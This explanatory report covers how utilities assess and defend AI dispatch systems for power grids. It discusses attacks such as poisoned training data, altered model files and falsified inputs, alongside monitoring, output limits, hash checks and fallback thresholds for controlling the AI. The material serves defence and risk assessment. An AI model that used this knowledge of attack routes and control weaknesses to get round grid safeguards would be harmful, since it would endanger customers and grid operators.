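If an attack gets past the earlier defences, operators can disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, studied attacks that link separate parts of a grid so that small disturbances feed each other and grow. The usual response, disconnecting customers in a preset order, is unreliable against these attacks. In one simulation, disconnecting customers at one bus stopped one attack but made another worse.

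The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether disconnecting a group of customers would stabilise the grid. An alarm program checks for growing oscillations. The network then makes a prediction for each group, using ten seconds of data from the whole grid. An operator or another program makes the final choice.

They simulated 12,808 combinations of attack and disconnection on a 14-bus grid, and used 2,561 of them for testing. The network was right 92% of the time. However, 77% of the disconnections in the test would not have worked, so a program that rejected every one would have been right 77% of the time. The separate results are more useful:

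- When the network judged a disconnection safe, it was right 95% of the time.
- It recognised 68% of the disconnections that would have worked and wrongly rejected the rest.

The researchers chose this cautious balance because a wrong disconnection could make the attack worse. For some attacks, no single disconnection worked, so even a perfect network could not have helped. The simulator failed to produce usable results for about half of the possible combinations. If those combinations involved the more severe attacks, the real success rate would be lower.

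Tackett and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled at least two points on the grid, but they did not test how the network handles false sensor readings or communication delays. They also note that SCADA usually collects data too slowly for this defence, so a utility would need faster measurements from the whole grid. Because of these gaps, the trial demonstrates the idea but does not show that it would protect a real grid.

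### Falling back to older methods

When a utility no longer trusts its AI, it can return to conventional software or manual operation. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for when to switch, so that staff do not have to argue about it during an emergency.

The fallback has to be good enough to run the grid. A persistence forecast, which assumes demand will stay the same, is simple and gives attackers few model weaknesses to exploit, but it fails when demand changes quickly. If demand rises by 3,000 MW between 4 and 6 p.m., a forecast made at 4 will be 3,000 MW too low by 6. A more accurate conventional forecast would cost little to keep running alongside the AI.

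An attacker might also want to trigger the fallback, and could do so without deceiving the AI. Repeatedly setting off a detector could force operators to use a less accurate forecast on the hottest day of the year. Falsified measurements will also cause errors in conventional dispatch software, so the fallback needs its own source of data, such as a few separately connected meters or staff who can telephone substations.

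## How to assess the security of an AI dispatch system

A dispatch system can be unsafe even if its forecasting model and attack detector did well in tests, for example if anyone with a stolen password can replace the model. Reliable limits on a model's output may prevent harm even if the model sometimes errs badly. To assess the whole system, a utility has to find out what wrong set-points could do to the grid, what could cause them and what would stop them.

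### Starting from the consequences

Consequence analysis considers the possible harm first and its likelihood later. In Stewart and colleagues' version for US utilities, engineers start by considering what would happen if an AI tool's output were missing, wrong or late. A planning study can arrive a day late without harm, but a program that switches off fallen power lines has to do so before they start a fire.

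The engineers then go through ten kinds of attack on machine learning from a list by OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software weaknesses. The list includes false inputs, poisoned training data, stolen models and outputs altered before they reach the operator. For each use of AI, they judge how badly these attacks could affect nine things: power supply to customers, safety, equipment, privacy, critical data, cost, reliability statistics, reputation and the staff's ability to understand what the system is doing.

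Stewart and colleagues give four examples:

| Use of AI | What an attack could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | False temperature readings cause staff to miss necessary maintenance | Lowest |
| Checking models against a central data store | Mislabelled data leads staff to accept a bad model | Moderate |
| Locating faults | False signals give the wrong location and delay repairs | Moderate to high |
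| Autonomous real-time control | False frequency readings make the system split the grid or reconnect it at the wrong moment | Highest |

The highest-rated uses need the strictest engineering controls. Operators should be able to switch the AI off and keep operating without it. If its output leaves the expected range or its confidence is low, control should pass to a person or to cautious fixed rules. A second model of a different design, or the old control system, should be ready to take over. Some utilities also run a watchdog program that raises an alert when the AI's input data looks wrong or its calculations take too long.

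The ratings depend on judgement, and Stewart and colleagues warn that a use they rate as moderate could be high at a utility that relies on it more. A utility should also check their full table before copying it, because the entry for cybersecurity software describes false thermostat data, which belongs under demand response. The ten kinds of attack don't list prompt injection separately, so anyone assessing a language model has to add it.

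Stewart and colleagues also rate the harm from going without AI as high for fault detection, because staff working by hand may take longer to find a dangerous fault, but only moderate for autonomous control. Utilities therefore have good reason to adopt autonomous control last, since it has the worst possible consequences and going without it would do only moderate harm.

### The Cognito workbook

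Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, turned this approach into five steps that a utility's staff can work through together:

1. Identify a problem and rate how well the utility handles it now.
2. Choose a use of AI that addresses the problem from a catalogue.
3. Check that the utility understands the risks and has the data, money, skills, compliance arrangements and clear goals it needs.
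4. Describe the planned system in detail and decide whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose controls that match the consequences.

A utility that only wants to understand the risks can stop partway through the third step.

The catalogue rates grid forecasting as moderate, because staff usually have hours to correct a bad forecast. It rates dispatch of distributed energy resources as high, because errors can spread across many local circuits, and autonomous control as highest, because it acts before anyone can check it. The catalogue has no separate entry for dispatching large power plants. One entry in the highest class includes AI that recommends actions to control-room operators, but the catalogue bases that rating on a lack of human oversight. Staff assessing an advisory dispatch system would therefore have to decide for themselves whether it belongs there.

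In the third step, staff score nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and add up the scores. A total of up to 15 counts as low risk, 16 to 30 as medium and 31 to 45 as high. The total can hide a potential disaster. Suppose a system could black out a region for days and kill people, so it scores 5 each for customers affected, duration and safety. Even if it also scores 5 each for cost, reliability statistics and reputation, its total is only 30, or medium risk, if the other three scores are 0. Staff should therefore look at the highest single scores as well as the total.

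### Attack graphs

Consequence analysis identifies which outputs need protection, and an attack graph maps how an attacker could reach them. Each point on the graph is a piece of software that an attacker could take over, and each arrow is a possible next step.

*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of analysing attack routes, using a reconstruction of the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The methods came from Aalto University in Finland and Lockheed Martin, an American defence company.

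The Aalto method gives each step a probability. If a program has known flaws with exploitability scores of e₁, e₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, the chance that an attacker can take it over is

1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Two flaws with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give a chance of 0.8. The researchers multiplied the chances along each route and combined them with a damage score for each program to get the expected impact of an attack. They then treated one device at a time as fully secure and recalculated the impact.

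The number of known flaws in a device was a poor guide to how important it was to secure. An engineering workstation had the most, with 170, but securing it did not reduce the attack's final impact because no route to the attacker's goal passed through it. The largest reduction came from securing a device near the attacker's entry point, which had 48 flaws.

In Lockheed Martin's method, software agents learn by trial and error which sequence of steps best achieves a given goal. The best sequence had three steps, each with a 77% chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 46% chance for the whole sequence. But all three steps used the same flaw, and if exploiting it once makes the later steps certain to work, the whole sequence has a 77% chance.

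Herttuainen and colleagues present weak evidence for their conclusion that both methods found the same route as the real hackers. The researchers allowed the agents to use only techniques associated with Sandworm, which guaranteed some agreement. The best sequence exploits a flaw with a catalogue number from 2016, after the attack, whereas US investigators found that the real hackers used valid logins. The researchers also had to assume a network layout because the Ukrainian company's is not public. In addition, Lockheed Martin was testing its own product.

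The probabilities are also unreliable. Under the Aalto formula, a program with ten flaws that each score 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of being compromised, however well a firewall protects it, because the formula treats every network link as open. An attack graph is therefore more useful for comparing places to put a defence than for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

The study did not include an AI dispatch system. To cover one, engineers would have to add the weather supplier, the training data, the model file and the software that passes set-points to the plants.

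### Test beds

Analysis on paper can miss faults that appear when the system runs. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes an Idaho National Laboratory programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience, that aims to find and reduce the risks of AI-enhanced grid management. The laboratory can also test full-size equipment at an 890-square-mile desert site with a utility power supply, where engineers can cause real electrical faults and equipment has to withstand extreme weather (Idaho National Laboratory, *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)*, 2026).

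The Energy Department has opened two test beds at Lawrence Livermore, another of its laboratories. Users of the first, Mjölnir, upload a grid AI model and run attacks against it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and how it compares with other models, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

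The second, Stormbreaker, tests language models and AI agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more components, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario harder until the model fails. Limit discovery is especially useful for dispatch because operators need to know how much storm damage a system can tolerate before they should stop using it.

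Neither Energy Department announcement includes test results, and Idaho's launch article explains the purpose of TAIGR but gives no failure rates. A utility choosing a dispatch system would need to know which systems failed, how often and under what conditions. Laboratories may have good reasons to withhold the details of a weakness, but they could still publish how many systems failed each test.

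### New York's audit of utilities

Regulators can't assess AI systems they don't know about. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive reports that the utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year.

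Regulators warned of "growing dependency" when they opened the inquiry described in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The warning was one of their reasons for the audit, not a conclusion from the utilities' answers. The regulators also listed hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks.

The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, which is broad enough to include both a customer-service chatbot and a program that dispatches power plants. The inventory will be most useful if each entry also records what the system can change without a person's approval and what happens when it fails, though even a complete inventory would not show whether any of the systems can withstand an attack.

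### What the rules require

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the main security rules for the North American grid. They are mandatory for companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards in the United States and describes them as results-based, meaning that they set goals and let each company choose the technology.

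An AI dispatch system in a high-voltage control room would therefore have to meet much the same requirements as other control software. Jones and colleagues match their questions about controls to individual standards:

| Question about the AI system | CIP standard |
|---|---|
| Where does it run, and how does data reach it? | CIP-005 and CIP-012 |
| Who would notice abnormal behaviour? | CIP-007 |
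| How would staff respond to an attack on the model? | CIP-008 |
| What must the supplier do about security? | CIP-013 |

These questions don't cover how wrong a model's output may be. A utility could control access, keep logs and vet its supplier, and still run a model that fails when two lines are out of service. Stewart and colleagues say that the standards are not fully equipped for risks specific to AI, and that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on a grid.

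The standards also place lighter requirements on equipment that NERC classes as low-impact, and they generally don't cover local distribution grids. In January 2026, NERC published a roadmap for improving the standards. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis) reports that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, including some newly registered wind, solar and battery sites. A NERC vice president told the American Public Power Association that the grid was changing faster than the standards. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists cloud computing and AI among the risks the review was meant to consider.

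A version of the CIP-003 standard that covers suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems took effect on 1 April 2026. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11* (2026) approved a later version. FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 standards to deal with virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several virtual ones. NERC is also considering a parallel set of "100-series" standards better suited to cloud services and outside suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

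The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and protect the system against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Utilities that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

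It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's requirements will cover every AI dispatch system. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that disconnects an overloaded line fits this description better than one that calculates the cheapest dispatch, even though the dispatch program could cause a larger outage.

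### Why attack probabilities are weak inputs

Many risk assessments multiply the damage from an event by its probability. This works fairly well for storms. If a region has had 12 damaging hurricanes in 60 years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is one every 3 to 10 years. Climate change may shift that rate, but the record gives the utility a reasonable starting point.

Attack frequency is much harder to estimate from past records than hurricane frequency. RTO Insider's *CIP* reports that NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident for 2025. That count is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one incident every 40 years to more than five a year. The upper figure is about 220 times the lower one, compared with about three times for the hurricanes. The count also leaves out incidents that don't meet the reporting rules.

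More years of data would narrow the range only if attackers kept behaving in the same way, but unlike hurricanes they adapt.

Consequence ratings avoid part of this problem because engineers can calculate the effect of losing 500 MW of generation without knowing the cause. If a hurricane, a software error and an attacker can all cause the same shortage, the hurricane risk alone may justify a control that prevents the shortage. Probability still matters for expensive controls that only stop attacks. For those, the utility can calculate a break-even probability, as in the earlier budget example.

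### A worked assessment: inputs and authority

The following example is invented. A grid operator serves 2 million customers, who use 5,000 MW at peak, or 1 MW for every 400 customers. It keeps 600 MW in reserve to cover the loss of its largest plant, which produces 500 MW. Every five minutes, an AI system recommends set-points for 40 plants, and a human operator accepts or rejects the whole set with one click.

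The first task is to map the system's inputs:

| Input | Source | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line flows and voltages | Substation meters, through SCADA and state estimation | Broken meter, lost data link, false data injection |
| Demand forecast | Customer meters and an outside weather feed | Lost meter links, unusual weather, altered feed |
| Lines and plants in service | Maintenance records | Late entry, typing mistake, stolen login |
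| The model | Monthly update from the supplier | Training error, altered file |

The next task is to find out how much authority the system has in practice. Officially it only gives advice, but it produces 480 set-points an hour, or 40 in each five-minute cycle. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 200 of the 300 seconds in every cycle. Nobody can work like that for a whole shift, so assessors assume that the operator accepts every set-point.

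A small attack graph shows where to limit the set-points. An attacker could affect them through the weather supplier, the meters or the model update. All three routes end at the software that sends set-points to the plants, so a limit there would apply to all of them. An attacker with a login to that software could bypass the AI, so the limit has to run on a separate computer with its own logins.

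### Rating hazards and attacks together

The engineers then list what could go wrong and calculate the physical result. They apply the N-1 criterion to the AI by treating its error as something that could coincide with the worst single equipment failure. For a shortage, the calculation is

customers cut off = 400 × (dispatch error + lost plant − reserve)

with all three quantities in megawatts. If the result is negative, nobody loses power. Outages last two hours in most cases, four for the overloaded line and six in a hurricane.

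| Case | Effect on dispatch | Customer-hours lost, AI error alone | With the worst equipment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flow sensor fails | 50 MW too little | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier's service fails for an hour while demand is rising | 500 MW too little | 0 | 320,000 |
| A hurricane cuts meter links, and the software reads the gaps as zero demand | 400 MW too little | 0 | 720,000 |
| An attacker alters the weather feed | 400 MW too little | 0 | 240,000 |
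| An attacker falsifies meter readings to hide an overload | Too much power on one line into a city | 0 | 1,280,000 |
| An attacker alters the model file | 1,500 MW too little | 720,000 | 1,120,000 |

The figure for the hidden overload assumes that a second line fails and the city loses 800 MW of imports. The hurricane row includes only the extra outages caused by wrong set-points, not those caused by the storm bringing down local wires.

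The hurricane and the altered weather feed cause the same 400 MW error, but the hurricane does three times as much damage because repairs take longer. It also makes a simultaneous plant failure more likely. An assessment that covered only attacks would miss the hurricane, the third most damaging case in the table.

On the Cognito scale, staff might give this system 4 for customers affected, 2 for duration, 3 for safety, 2 for equipment, 0 for privacy, 1 for critical data and 3 each for cost, reliability statistics and reputation. The total is 21, or medium risk. The table is more useful than the total for choosing controls, because it shows which failure causes the damage.

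### Testing the worst cases

Engineers test the altered model file first, because it is the only case that cuts off customers without any equipment failure. They load an altered model into a simulator and see whether the file check, the limits or the operators stop it. To test the hidden overload, they feed the simulator false readings that pass bad-data detection, then record the true flows on the lines. An attack search and worst-case proofs can help find dangerous inputs that the engineers did not think of.

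For the hurricane, assessors use limit discovery, removing more and more lines and meter links until a recommended dispatch breaks an operating limit. Suppose that no dispatch breaks a limit in 300 simulated storms with up to two lines out and 10% of meters missing, but that violations occur in 12 of 300 storms with three lines out. The operator then knows roughly when to stop relying on the system.

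Zero failures in 300 tests shows, with 95% confidence, that the system's failure rate in storms like those tested is below about 1%. The system makes 288 recommendations a day, so a 1% failure rate could still mean about three bad ones every stormy day.

Stewart and colleagues recommend starting trials on the real grid in "shadow mode", in which the AI makes recommendations that nobody carries out. Their example of success is that 99% of recommendations prove correct, which for this system would allow more than 1,000 wrong recommendations a year. To show with 95% confidence that the system makes fewer than one error a year, the operator would need about three years of shadow mode without an error, and the supplier would have replaced the model about 36 times by then. Testing alone therefore can't make the system safe enough, and the operator needs a check on every recommendation.

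### Setting limits and a fallback

With 600 MW in reserve and a largest plant of 500 MW, the formula allows the AI's recommended total to be up to 100 MW too low without a single plant failure putting customers at risk. The operator therefore compares that total with a separate estimate of demand and rejects the recommendation if they differ by more than 100 MW.

The separate estimate must not depend on the same customer meters and weather feed. While frequency is steady, plant output plus imports equals demand plus losses, so meters at 40 plants and a few border lines can provide the estimate even when a hurricane has cut off thousands of customer meters. If the two figures normally differ by about 30 MW, random differences would exceed the limit about once every four days, which is few enough false alarms for staff to handle.

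The limit on the total would not stop an altered model from moving generation to the wrong places. A conventional power flow check on each recommendation would catch the resulting overloads if the readings were correct. Neither measure helps when an attacker has falsified the readings for a particular line.

Addressing the remaining danger requires secure meters. If the operator is normally willing to pay $20 to prevent one customer-hour of outage, preventing the hidden overload would be worth $25.6 million. If securing every important meter costs $1 million a year, the protection is worth its cost only if the chance of such an outage is above about 4% a year. That seems high for an attack that must also coincide with a line failure. Securing only the ten meters around the vulnerable line would be much easier to justify if it costs $100,000 a year and stops the same attack, because the break-even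 chance falls to about 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years.

If the AI is unavailable or fails a check, conventional dispatch software takes over. In the table, demand rises by 500 MW in an hour, so it takes 12 minutes to use up the 100 MW margin. A handover that takes ten minutes is fast enough, but one that takes half an hour is not. Operators should practise it and time it. They switch to the fallback when:

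- two recommendations in a row fail to arrive;
- the recommended total is more than 100 MW from the separate estimate;
- more than two lines are out of service unexpectedly;
- more than 10% of meters have stopped reporting;
- the model file does not match its stored hash.

With these measures, a single plant failure no longer leads to power cuts in any of the table's shortage cases, but two plant failures still would. If a hurricane disabled two 500 MW plants while the AI's total was 100 MW too low, the shortage would be 500 MW and 200,000 customers would lose power. Better AI security could remove only a fifth of that shortage, so the operator should also arrange extra reserve before a hurricane arrives.

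### Deciding when to reassess

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the Cognito process every year or so, and whenever a utility considers a new use of AI. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating models about once a year or after major changes to the grid. A yearly review is too slow for a model that changes every month, so the operator could run the simulated storms and attacks automatically on each new version and reject any that does worse than the last.

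Some changes call for a new assessment of the whole system. If the largest plant produced 550 MW instead of 500, the safe limit on AI errors would fall from 100 MW to 50. A new data source would add a route for attackers, and a new supplier might use the same cloud provider as the fallback system does. Letting the AI send set-points without approval would be the biggest change, even if the software stayed the same.

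Staff behaviour can also change how much authority the system has in practice. If staff rejected one recommendation in 50 during the first month and one in 5,000 a year later, the model may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. The network operator can find out by putting wrong recommendations into training exercises and counting how many the staff reject.
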